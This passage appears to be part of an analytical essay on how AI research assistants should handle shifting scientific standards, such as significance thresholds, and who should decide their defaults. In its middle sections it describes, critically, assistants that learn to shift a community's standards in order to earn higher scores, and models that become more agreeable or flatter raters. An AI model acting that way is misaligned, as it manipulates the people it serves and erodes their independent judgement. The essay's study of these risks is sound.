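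Even when given the right document, a model may apply only part of the change. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline revisions, giving them the old recommendation and the text of the new guideline each time. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the revision in 98.0% of its answers but fully applied it in only 77.9%. Many of the gaps were minor, and 91.6% of its answers were clinically correct. The typical faults were a missing qualifier, the wrong patient group or the wrong strength of recommendation.

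Zeng and colleagues looked most closely at a small model, Qwen3-4B. It kept outdated content in 10.7% of cases where the guideline had changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation, compared with 3.0% where it had added something new. Demoting p = 0.03 from "significant" to "suggestive" is a change of strength, so it may be among the harder changes to apply. Telling the model to prioritize the new text reduced outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3% of all cases, but the share of cases in which the model fully applied the update rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%.

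That fits other evidence that instructions alone have a weak effect. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) notes that telling a model to answer from a document has widely varying effects, depending on the phrasing and the model. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests models on instructions that break the conventions of their training, and describes their difficulty as "cognitive inertia". A separate check after the writing might work better. It would compare the text with each clause of the rule and could catch, for example, the word "significant" if it had been removed from the results but left in the abstract.

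### Reporting under several standards

An assistant could also give the psychologist the whole table. The developer then doesn't have to choose one convention, and readers can see that the four sentences apply different conventions to the same data. This is probably the most honest option for a dispute like the one over 0.005, which no authority has settled.

It is also long. An average psychology article has about 17 p-values, so four sentences for each would make 68. The psychologist has a thesis due and may well copy the first row and delete the rest. A journal could prevent that by requiring one row in the main text, chosen before anyone sees the data, and the others in a supplement.

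Four verdicts can also look more thorough than they are. They all rest on the same questionnaire and the same analysis, so if the questionnaire measures anxiety badly, all four are wrong. Someone also has to decide which standards to include, because a geneticist, for example, gains nothing from learning that a result would have counted as significant under the 2003 rules for candidate genes.

### Learning from scientists' reactions

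The remaining option is for the assistant to keep learning from what scientists do with its drafts. They accept some sentences, edit others and delete the rest, and the developer trains the assistant on these choices or the software stores them as memories. The assistant can then pick up a change in standards before anyone writes it down. If reviewers start asking for confidence intervals, psychologists will start adding them to the drafts, and the assistant will learn to include them.

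A weakness of learning from users is that they have interests of their own. If psychologists keep the drafts that call a result significant and reject the ones that call it exploratory, the assistant will learn to write "significant", even though their standards of evidence haven't changed. In The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, Avi Staiman and Hong Zhou (2026) describe a study of 38 people's conversations with AI over two weeks. Giving a model information about its user often made it more agreeable. Condensed profiles of the user had the largest effect in three of the five models, while one model showed no significant change.

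A developer could reduce this bias by collecting ratings from a whole field, including people with no stake in the result. But that still assumes the field's judgement doesn't change while the assistant learns it.

### Shifting the judgement instead of meeting it

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the preferences an AI is trained to satisfy can change. It mostly discusses one person's preferences but notes that the model could be adapted to a group's norms. Let θₜ be the community's standard in month t, let aₜ be what the assistant does that month, and let R(a, θ) be the score that a community with standard θ gives to action a. Ordinary training treats θ as fixed. Here, θₜ₊₁ can depend on aₜ, so the assistant's work can affect the standard people use to judge it the next month.

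Take a community that is either strict or lenient about unregistered results, with these invented scores:

| The assistant writes | Strict community's score | Lenient community's score |
|---|---|---|
| "Exploratory" | 1 | 0 |
| "Significant" | −2 | 3 |

Suppose a strict community gets used to "significant" after reading it for a month, and turns lenient. Which policy earns the most over a year depends on whose judgement counts:

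- *Current standard*, the sum of R(aₜ, θₜ): each month's community scores that month's work. Writing "exploratory" all year earns 12. Writing "significant" all year earns −2 + 11 × 3 = 31.
- *Final standard*, the sum of R(aₜ, θ₁₂): the community at the end of the year scores everything. Writing "exploratory" earns 12 and "significant" earns 36.
- *Initial standard*, the sum of R(aₜ, θ₀): the community at the start scores everything. Writing "exploratory" earns 12 and "significant" earns −24.

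Scoring by the current standard rewards the assistant for wearing the community down, even though it sounds democratic. The assistant doesn't have to intend to manipulate anyone, because training reinforces whatever scores well. A shorter horizon helps in this example, since "exploratory" wins by 2 to 1 over two months and the shift becomes the better strategy only from the third month. But Carroll and colleagues show that short horizons cause other problems. A recommender system that optimizes only one step ahead will serve clickbait, because its objective leaves out the later loss of trust.

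Scoring by the final standard is worse, because shifting the community scores higher even within a single month, 3 to 1. This method ignores how people came to their later view, though one can defend it by arguing that people judge more wisely in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues compare it to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate an answer after reading it. Flattering or misleading the rater can then raise the score.

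The initial standard looks safe here only because the community started out strict. If it had started out lenient, the assistant would earn 3 a month for writing "significant" and would keep doing so after the community had reformed, pushing the community back towards its old habits. Carroll and colleagues note that periodic retraining may not fix this, because people whose preferences the system has locked in will express the same preferences again. Following an initial standard can also produce a result that the people who held it would hate. In their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an assistant helps a man become a poet because that is his greatest ambition, but he is miserable as one.

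The same numbers could describe an excellent reform. With the labels swapped, a community at first resents an assistant that insists on registration, then comes to value it. Changing the community's mind still scores higher, and this time most reformers would approve. Carroll and colleagues make this point about their own examples, where telling a different story about the same mathematics can make the influence look welcome. A formula that uses only the scores therefore cannot distinguish the two cases.

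They compare eight objectives, and each either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious to be of much use. The most cautious allows only policies that every version of the person would prefer to having no assistant, and often only doing nothing qualifies. The p = 0.03 study may be a lucky exception, because a sentence that gives the estimate, the interval, the p-value and the lack of registration should be acceptable to both strict and lenient psychologists without pushing either group towards the other's standard.

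### How far behind does everyone fall?

A newer model describes what happens when both the world and the users keep moving. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate people who each have a personal assistant. The best values to hold drift at speed v. Users learn from experience at rate w, the assistant updates its picture of its user at rate λ, and it pulls the user towards that picture with strength α. When the drift is steady,

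gap between user and assistant = v / λ,

user's distance behind the world = v(α + λ) / (λw).

With the paper's default settings (α and λ both 0.1, w at 0.05), users trail by 40v, compared with 20v without an assistant. Raising λ to 0.5 reduces the lag to 24v, so an assistant that updates quickly does much less harm. After a sudden, extreme change in the environment, users with a weak assistant recovered, while those with a strong one stayed stuck. The stuck users kept using the assistant because they and it still agreed, so user satisfaction would be a poor warning sign.

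The model somewhat understates what an assistant can do, because its assistant knows only the user's past and so can only hold her back. A research assistant that showed the psychologist a failed replication of her own study would help her move forward. But the model seems fair for an assistant that learns its standards only from users' reactions.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build more directly on changing preferences. They would judge an AI system by how it affects changes in people's preferences over time. Good changes, in their view, are coherent, grounded in evidence, protected from manipulation and endorsed by people on reflection, and they leave people able to choose under uncertainty. This is close to a field's reflective standard but much harder to compute than a rating. A developer could approximate part of it by showing psychologists both versions of a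 sentence, with the best argument for each, and asking which they would want their field to use.

### Nine centuries of changing values

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, tried to make the problem of changing values testable. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, including books, legal documents and newspapers. For each of the nine centuries, they trained a small and a large version of Llama 3 on that century's text. The 18 models stand in for people of their time. They gave each model a questionnaire on moral dilemmas and worldviews and converted its answers into 19 numbers, which can be used to measure how close two sets of values are.

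An AI system then moves through the centuries, learning from each model's stated preferences, and faces three tasks:

- *Follow*: stay close to the values of the current century.
- *Predict*: get close to the values of later centuries.
- *Coevolve*: do this while the human stand-in also learns from the AI, and see whether the pair moves towards later values or gets stuck.

Qiu and colleagues compared retraining a system on each century's preferences as they arrive with training it on a forecast that extends the recent trend. Forecasting had no reliable advantage. With a method that trains directly on people's choices, retraining on current preferences scored slightly higher even on the prediction task (31.7 against 31.3). With a method that uses a reward model, forecasting scored higher on the prediction task (29.5 against 23.3) and also on the tracking task, which it wasn't designed for.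 Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory.

The models are also doubtful stand-ins for past centuries. Llama 3 was trained on the modern internet before it was trained on thirteenth-century text, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their models have limited ability to reflect historical trends. Almost all of the historical text is in English.

Later work uses surveys of real people. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) trains five open models to forecast the next round of a values survey in China and the United States from earlier rounds and major events. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) asked four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to describe the values of 40 countries, and compared their answers with surveys from about 1999 to 2023. The models placed most countries near their latest surveyed position, but lagged it by several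 years. They understated how much values had changed, described change where there had been little, and rarely reproduced reversals.

The three tasks would carry over to science quite well. Journal policies and reporting guidelines have exact dates, so a test could proceed year by year instead of century by century. *Coevolve* matters most if scientists learn their methods from the assistant. The scoring would need to change, because *ProgressGym* counts movement towards later values as progress, which can't distinguish a reform from a fad that lasted. In science, one can often check whether the later rule let through fewer false findings.

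It would be risky for an assistant to act on predictions of how standards will change. In 2019, someone extrapolating from the debate over p-values could have forecast that researchers would abandon the phrase "statistically significant". An assistant that acted on that forecast would have enforced a standard its field never adopted. If models rarely reproduce reversals even in hindsight, they are unlikely to predict one.

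### What should change a default?

If the psychologist is submitting to a journal that requires the word "exploratory", the assistant should use it from the day the policy takes effect, whatever anyone thinks of the policy. A default, which applies when she hasn't named a journal, needs more care than a single journal's rule because it affects people who never chose it.

Pressure is easier to detect than fashion, because it usually comes after the data have been collected. A developer could therefore let users argue for any change they like but apply it only to studies that haven't started collecting data. A researcher with a p-value of 0.08 would then gain nothing by arguing against the 0.05 threshold. The rule would also protect her if her field adopted a threshold of 0.005 next week. She chose 64 people per group with 0.05 in mind, which is too few for 0.005, so the assistant should report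 her result under the old threshold and mention the new one.

Fashion is harder to recognise, since a fad and a reform can both produce editorials, citations and converts. The successful reforms also produced a result that their opponents had to take seriously, such as Arago's bright spot or the genetic associations that held up in larger samples. So before changing a default, a developer should look for evidence that the new rule does better on something that defenders of the old rule also care about, such as how often findings replicate.

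That evidence has to come from sources the assistant hasn't influenced. Once an assistant starts writing "exploratory", more papers will contain the word, so counting them can't show whether the change was wise. Carroll and colleagues' argument is a reason to give extra weight to replications and to the judgement of scientists who haven't been using the assistant.

Rudner's point about hypotheses also applies to defaults: the more harm a mistaken change would do, the more evidence it needs. Stating that an analysis wasn't registered takes a few words and hides nothing, so modest evidence is enough to make it a default. Refusing to call p = 0.03 significant could keep someone from publishing, and the case for it is still disputed. On present evidence, a sensible default for the psychologist's assistant would be to give the estimate, the interval and the exact p-value, state that she didn't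 register the analysis, and use "significant" in the 0.05 sense only if her journal does. The assistant would mention the 0.005 proposal if she asked.

Staiman and Zhou want an assistant's rubrics, source-selection rules and memory to be open to inspection, versioned and subject to human review. For a change of default, that could mean a public notice like this invented one:

- *Change*: the assistant now labels unregistered analyses as exploratory.
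- *Scope*: psychology experiments that start collecting data after 1 March. Fieldwork and theory are exempt.
- *Reason*: the evidence for the change, and the best argument against it.
- *Example*: the p = 0.03 study, as the assistant would have reported it before and after.
- *Reversal*: the old default returns if, after three years, unregistered findings replicate as often as registered ones.

Setting the condition for reversal in advance, like registering an analysis plan, matters because people who have campaigned for a rule will find reasons to keep it. A developer could also introduce the change in a randomly chosen half of the participating laboratories. The field could then compare the two halves, and a bad rule would not reach everyone at once.

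If the rule is in a document, the developer can easily reverse a change by restoring the previous version. If the developer has trained the rule into the model, reversing the change means training again or keeping the old model available. Either way, papers written while the change was in effect stay in the literature, but readers can find them if each one states which version of the standard the assistant used.

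## Who should decide which standard an assistant follows?

Today, an employee of an AI company would usually decide whether an assistant should start labeling unregistered analyses as exploratory, because nobody else can change the default in a general-purpose model. But researchers, journals, learned societies, governments and scientific academies all have some claim to the decision, and several of them have started making rules.

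Whoever decides should understand the research and have some right to bind the people affected. They should also be able to act before a rule goes out of date, tolerate people who disagree, and undo their mistakes. It is hard to find anyone who does well on all of these.

### The researcher using the tool

The simplest answer is to let the psychologist decide. She knows why she recruited 64 people per group and which anxiety questionnaire her colleagues trust. If she chooses badly, she spoils only one study. Thousands of researchers choosing separately would also keep more methods in use than a single default would.

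*Charting a Course for AI in Science* (Aiken, Batalis and Tananbaum, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools in their work, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 27% thought they had enough training. Leaving the choice of standard to the user often means leaving it to the developer, because a psychologist who doesn't know that her assistant picked a standard hasn't chosen one herself. A user who does know may be tempted to choose a looser standard, for example if her thesis is due and her result has a p-value of 0.08.

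Researchers also disagree about how much to hand over. Angelini and Lyrvall (2026), in *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work*, analysed a survey that asked 3,785 PhD students how comfortable they were using AI for five research tasks. The students fell into four groups:

- 44% were fairly comfortable using AI to track and summarise papers, but much less so using it to write, analyse data or design experiments.
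- 34% were uncomfortable with all five uses.
- 16% were comfortable with all five.
- 7% mostly answered "don't know".

The students volunteered, and people can be comfortable with a practice without thinking it legitimate. Still, the largest group would presumably want an assistant to find the papers on sample size and let them choose the size themselves, while the 16% might be happy to let the assistant choose.

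### Journals and publishers

Journals have more leverage over the psychologist than anyone else does, because she needs to publish. They also write specific, dated rules, which an assistant can look up. Jamieson and McNutt mention in *Safeguarding the Norms and Values of Science* that in 2024 *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* began requiring authors to report more about their survey samples and how they weighted them.

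Publishers now regulate the use of AI as well. *Using AI in peer review with confidence* (Panda, 2026) explains the policy of Elsevier, one of the largest publishers. Reviewers may use AI to improve the wording and structure of a report they have written, or to search the background literature. They must use a private tool that doesn't keep, share or learn from what they type. They may not paste in any part of the manuscript, and they must disclose any use beyond basic spelling and grammar checks.

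PREreview, a platform where people publicly review papers that journals haven't yet published, requires reviewers to declare when they use AI to generate ideas or structure a review (Sansing, 2026, *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*). The review then carries an "AI-supported" label and doesn't count towards the reviewer's public record of work. Sansing expects the policy to keep changing and promises to explain the changes openly. The organisers of the AAAI-26 conference, by contrast, ran an AI reviewer themselves.

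This variety is useful while nobody knows which policy is best. An author who thinks one journal's rule is foolish can submit to another journal, and a journal can drop a bad rule without waiting for the whole field. The weakness is that most publishers are businesses. Elsevier forbids reviewers to give manuscripts to AI tools while building AI into its own editorial systems. Confidentiality is a good reason for the ban, but the company may also gain from it.

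### Learned societies

A learned society has a better claim to speak for a discipline, since its members have to live with its rules and know the work well enough to write exceptions to them. In 2012 the American Political Science Association declared that researchers have an ethical duty to share their data and explain how they produced and analysed it. Jamieson and McNutt quote the 2022 revision, which makes an exception for commercial data, social media data and other material that researchers often can't release in raw form. Researchers who can't release it should instead provide detailed summary statistics and clear documentation.

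But the revision took ten years, and a society has few ways to enforce its advice. Briggs and colleagues found that political scientists kept reporting almost only significant results throughout that decade. A society may also lack a single view to enforce, as when the American Statistical Association was divided over p-values.

### A president's definition of good science

Governments can enforce their rules because they pay for much of the research. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", that sets out nine principles for science at federal agencies. The work should be reproducible, transparent, collaborative, built on falsifiable hypotheses, subject to unbiased peer review and free from conflicts of interest. Scientists should be open about error and uncertainty, question their own assumptions and accept negative results. Replication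 reformers had campaigned for several of these principles for years.

The order requires agencies to publish the data, analyses and models behind the scientific information they produce or use, except where the law protects it. Agencies also had to restore the first Trump administration's scientific integrity policies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025). Those policies are meant to stop officials from suppressing or altering research. Career staff called scientific integrity officers used to enforce them at many agencies. Under the order, political appointees evaluate alleged violations, as Barbati-Dajches (2026) describes in *A Not So Happy Anniversary*, a review for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists.

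Supporters start from failed replications. The White House's *A New Golden Age* (2026), a report by the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, cites failures in psychology and economics and an estimate that irreproducible laboratory findings misdirect $28 billion of biomedical research a year. Kratsios also argues that research that receives so much public money should be more accountable to the public. Donovan (2026) disputes this claim and several others in *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*. Kratsios has a fair point, because taxpayers pay for the research, patients take the drugs, and an elected government is the only one of these possible deciders that they can vote out.

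Most of the critics discussed here object less to the principles than to the people applying them. David Michaels and Wendy Wagner argued in *Science* that appointees could use the order to override agency scientists, according to The Daily Climate's *Trump’s “gold standard science” order gives politics control over public health*. Barbati-Dajches adds that tobacco and fossil fuel companies have long demanded public data as a way to block regulation, since officials might then ignore any health study based on confidential records. Gehrke and Pacenza (2026), in *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression*, say agencies have cited the gold standard as a reason for removing scientific information from public view. A writer for The Wildlife Society at first hoped the order would lead agencies to rely more on peer-reviewed research, but lost much of that hope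 after seeing how they interpreted it (*Judge order creates obstacle for Trump’s climate agenda*).

People can accept the same principle but mean different things by it. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, call a result reproducible if other people get it again from the same data and code. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, calls a finding reproducible if independent researchers confirm it by several methods. This definition appears in *Leading in Gold Standard Science* (2025), the NIH's plan for carrying out the order. If an assistant had to make the writing-exercise study "reproducible", under the first definition it would tell the psychologist to share her code, and under the second it would tell her to find colleagues who could test the finding with other methods.

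Barbati-Dajches found that by May 2026, three science agencies had gone back to older integrity policies that don't clearly explain what happens after a complaint. The policies of three others, including the NIH, had disappeared from their usual web addresses. The order sets no deadline for new policies. A bill that would write such protections into law has reached the Senate.

The order tells agencies how to conduct and manage their own scientific activities, but in the July report Kratsios wants its requirements enforced across all federally funded research. Agencies had 90 days to submit plans for carrying out the report, according to the University of Washington's *OSTP Releases “Science”* (2026). A separate proposal from the White House budget office would put political appointees in charge of all federal grant decisions. Krieger (2026) reports in *Three Looming Executive Branch Threats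 to Science for the Public Good* that the proposal drew nearly 500,000 comments, 95% of them critical, and that both houses of Congress passed budget bills delaying it until 11 December. Krieger is a health researcher whose grant the administration cancelled.

Kratsios also warns in the report that AI working from a flawed knowledge base will "entrench bad science", and he wants common technical standards so that automated checks can plug into journals' submission systems, grant platforms and private companies' AI research tools. Checks that rerun a paper's code would be useful under any government, but the same connection could spread a disputed definition of good science to every assistant at once.

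The people best placed to object are also losing their independence. In June 2026 the administration removed job protections from federal epidemiologists and other government scientists, as Vergano (2026) reports in *White House reclassifies federal epidemiologists and other scientists*. The Environmental Protection Agency has replaced its independent research office with a unit under the agency's head, according to *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* (Graham, 2026). Courts still provide some protection. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the energy secretary had skirted the law by having a small group of like-minded scientists write a report on climate change. But the ruling concerned how he set up the group, and judges can't be expected to decide which statistical test an assistant should use.

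### What developers tell their models

AI developers already make most of these decisions, and two of them have published the principles they use. In the constitution it released in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence, even when that means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies. Claude should give a balanced account where informed people disagree because the evidence is ambiguous or their values differ. In its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI asks them to describe the significant views on a disputed question and weight them by the evidence. Users can change many of the defaults.

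These are sensible rules for questions of fact. An assistant that waited for an official body to stop endorsing a finding might keep repeating it for years after the evidence contradicted it. A government could also easily change such an assistant's answers by changing an agency's website.

They are less help with evaluative standards. Evidence can show how many false alarms a threshold of 0.05 allows, but not how many are acceptable. An assistant can present both sides of the dispute over lowering the threshold to 0.005 in proportion to the evidence, but it still has to choose how to describe the psychologist's p = 0.03. Neither document specifies a significance threshold, so that choice comes from training data and raters' preferences, which are much harder for outsiders to inspect than a constitution.

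The best argument for letting developers decide is that they can act quickly. A company can correct a bad default in a day, and it can test the correction on thousands of example studies first. But its interests differ from the scientific community's, because it wants researchers to keep using the product, and they may prefer an assistant that calls their results significant.

Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this kind of power has been moving from universities to companies. In 2021 the US government set aside $1.5 billion for academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent about as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone. By 2024, companies were producing 90% of notable AI models. Chesterman and Loy worry that academics will depend on systems they can't inspect or reproduce, making it hard to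 claim that they check knowledge independently. They think universities can't compete at building the models and should concentrate instead on judging the quality of research and recording where data came from and what part AI played.

That seems a reasonable division of labour, but a university can only judge a default it can see. It would also have to keep training people to analyse data themselves, because someone who has always relied on an assistant to choose the test is unlikely to notice when it chooses the wrong one.

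### A council for AI in science

A standing council could be quicker than a learned society and more independent than a company. In 2024 a working group of scientists and other experts proposed one at the US National Academies, called the Strategic Council on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Science. It would monitor how scientists use AI, watch for threats to scientific norms, and regularly update its guidance. Explaining the proposal, Jamieson and McNutt argue that scientists have always had to update how they honour norms such as transparency, and that AI is changing too quickly for occasional reports to keep up. McNutt was president of the National Academy of Sciences at the time, so the proposal had influential support.

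The council doesn't appear to have become the regular source of guidance that the group wanted. Two years later, Aiken and colleagues still found researchers largely working things out for themselves, and they named the National Academies only as one of several organisations well placed to bring people together. They called for permanent forums, led by scientists, to share evidence and test new norms, and thought no single body needed to be in charge.

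A council can collect evidence from many fields and revise its advice on a schedule, as the board behind the TOP Guidelines on transparency did, although its revision took about three years. But critics already complain that a few reformers have too much influence over everyone's methods, and a national council on AI would give a similarly small group much more. An international body would have an even harder job. The International Mathematical Union could endorse the Leiden Declaration because mathematicians largely agree about what a proof is, and no comparable agreement exists across all the sciences.

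### Self-government, criticism and the public

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic argument for leaving scientists alone in his 1962 essay *The Republic of Science*. He compared scientists to people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle, who work fastest if each can see what the others are doing and fits the next piece wherever it has become possible. A supervisor directing everyone would slow them down, because nobody can foresee how the pieces will fit. Scientists keep common standards without a central authority because each can judge work in nearby fields, and these overlapping neighbourhoods together cover all of science.

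Polanyi's argument counts against a government or council that dictates methods, and also against an assistant with hidden defaults. In his account, scientists adjust to one another because they can see one another's choices. If a thousand laboratories use the same test because one company made it the default, each will see the others using it and take their apparent agreement as support for the test.

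Polanyi trusted scientists to judge one another fairly. Helen Longino, whose list of theoretical virtues was so different from Kuhn's, thought that communities have to earn that trust. She set out four conditions for effective criticism, which she refined in her 2002 book *The Fate of Knowledge*:

- *Venues*: critics have public places to make their case, and the community takes criticism as seriously as original research.
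- *Uptake*: over time, people change their beliefs and practices in response to good criticism.
- *Public standards*: critics and defenders appeal to shared standards, which are open to criticism too.
- *Tempered equality*: arguments count whatever the power or status of the person making them, although people can still give weight to expertise.

These work quite well as a checklist for an assistant's defaults. A public list of proposed changes, with replies, would count as a venue, but a feedback button doesn't, because other users can't read the complaints. Uptake requires the developer to change a default when a critic is right, or explain why not. Equality would be the hardest condition to meet, since a company will naturally listen more to a pharmaceutical firm with 10,000 subscriptions than to a graduate student with a good argument.

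Longino's conditions mostly concern people who take part in the debate, while the philosopher Philip Kitcher asks what everyone else is owed. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), he argues that scientists should pursue the questions that representatives of the whole society would choose after learning about the science and one another's needs. *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011) extends this argument to how scientists certify findings, a process he says outsiders should be able to understand and accept. He doesn't want truth decided by vote, or research priorities set by polling people who haven't had a chance to learn about the options.

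Kitcher's procedure is an ideal, and no country carries it out. But his answer to Polanyi is still strong where mistakes hurt people outside science. Residents of a town exposed to dioxin have a stake in how pathologists count borderline tumours, though they don't belong to what Polanyi called the republic of science.

*Critically Engaged Pragmatism* applies some of these ideas to AI tools that assess research. Under the proposal, scientific communities would examine each tool for each purpose, because a tool that is reliable for one job may be misleading in another. For instance, a checker that is good at finding coding errors shouldn't decide who gets a grant. Scientists have misused a measure in this way before, when committees came to judge individual researchers by journal impact factors, which are based on how often people cite a journal's articles. Makers would publish how they designed,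 trained and tested a tool so that communities could see which mistakes it tends to make. The rules for these reports would change as people discovered new errors and new ways of gaming the tools.

Examining every tool for every purpose would be a lot of work, particularly when a new model arrives every few months, and small fields may not have anyone to do it. But the proposal avoids a common mistake in the debate over who should decide, which is assuming that one answer will work for every use.

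### Comparing the candidates

A rough comparison looks like this:

| | Expertise | Legitimacy | Speed | Room for dissent | Ease of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Best on her own study | Covers only her own work | Immediate | High | Easy, if she notices the mistake |
| Journals and publishers | Good within their fields | Covers what they publish | Months | Fairly high, as authors can go elsewhere | Fairly easy |
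| Learned societies | High | Strong among members | Years | Moderate | Slow |
| Governments | Uneven | Elected, but easily partisan | Fast by decree | Low if appointees enforce the rules | Courts and elections |
| Developers | Uneven across fields | Weak | Days | Low if a few models dominate | Easy, if the company agrees |
| Standing council | High | Depends on who appoints it | Months to years | Depends on its members | Moderate |

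Those who can act fastest tend to have the weakest right to decide for other people. Developers can change an assistant in days but answer mainly to customers and investors, while scientific societies answer to their members but may take a decade. However, only some changes are urgent. A model that has begun inventing data needs fixing today, but a significance threshold that has lasted a century can wait another year for a proper debate. It would be reasonable to let developers correct plain errors at once but require them to wait for someone else to decide before changing a convention.

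### Dividing the decision

It makes sense to divide the decision among several groups. Users would choose among the standards their field still takes seriously, scientific communities would set the conventions, the public would have a say where mistakes harm it, and developers would disclose their defaults.

The psychologist, for example, would choose before collecting data between a significance test at the 5% level and a report of estimates without a verdict, since psychologists defend both. She couldn't choose to hide that she tried 16 analyses, because no part of her field defends that. If her journal has a rule, the assistant would follow it. The assistant would also state which defaults it applied and where they came from, so readers who disagree could redo the analysis.

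The public's role begins if a health service wants to offer the exercise in place of some therapy sessions. A false alarm would then deprive patients of treatment that works, and a missed effect would deprive them of a cheap form of help. Statisticians can calculate how much worse a false alarm would have to be than a missed effect to justify a stricter threshold, but they have no special knowledge of how much worse it is. A panel of patients and taxpayers could hear both sides and judge that, much as Kitcher suggests.

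This also limits the public's role. The panel decides how bad each mistake would be, but it has no say in whether the exercise worked. Heather Douglas set the same limit on scientists' own values, and it would apply equally to a minister or a president. A government could legitimately demand stronger evidence before paying for a treatment, but it couldn't tell an assistant to report a weaker effect.

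Disclosure is the easiest part of the arrangement, and the other parts depend on it because communities can't object to a default they don't know about. Developers have some reason to resist, because a detailed list of defaults would help competitors and give critics something to quote. Journals could press developers to disclose by asking authors to state the assistant's defaults along with its name, and funders could do the same for grants.

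### When the community is split

This arrangement assumes that a field has conventions and knows which alternatives it still takes seriously. During a real dispute it may have neither.

An assistant can't tell which standards are still in contention by counting their supporters. Dozens of researchers signed the proposal to lower the significance threshold to 0.005, and dozens signed the main reply. In 2019 many researchers still studied candidate genes for depression, although specialists in psychiatric genetics had largely given up on them. An assistant that offered every method with supporters would still have offered candidate-gene studies. One that followed only the specialists would have been right, but someone would have had to decide who the specialists were, and the candidate-gene researchers would have claimed to be specialists too.

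A developer also has to set a default while the argument continues, and many users will keep it. In the dispute over thresholds, the assistant can report the estimate, the interval and the exact p-value, which both sides can use. With the two definitions of "reproducible", it can say which one it means and use the NIH's in an application to the NIH. Other disputes have no neutral option. If half of a field thinks a method is worthless, the assistant takes a side whether it suggests the method or leaves it out. Asking each user would be fairer, but most users have less time to study the dispute than the people conducting it.

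Some disagreements are about whether research should happen at all. According to Krieger, the budget office's proposed rule would forbid federally funded research on disparate impact, such as whether a pollutant or a policy harms some communities more than others. Many public health researchers consider such work essential. An assistant asked to design such a study has to either help or decline. Under the divided arrangement, the government could refuse to fund the study, but researchers with other funding could still get the assistant's help.

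It is less clear who would hold a developer to that if the government objected. The Department of Energy has signed agreements with 24 organisations, including leading AI companies, as part of its programme to speed up science with AI. A company with such an agreement may find it easier to change a default than to defend the researchers who rely on it.
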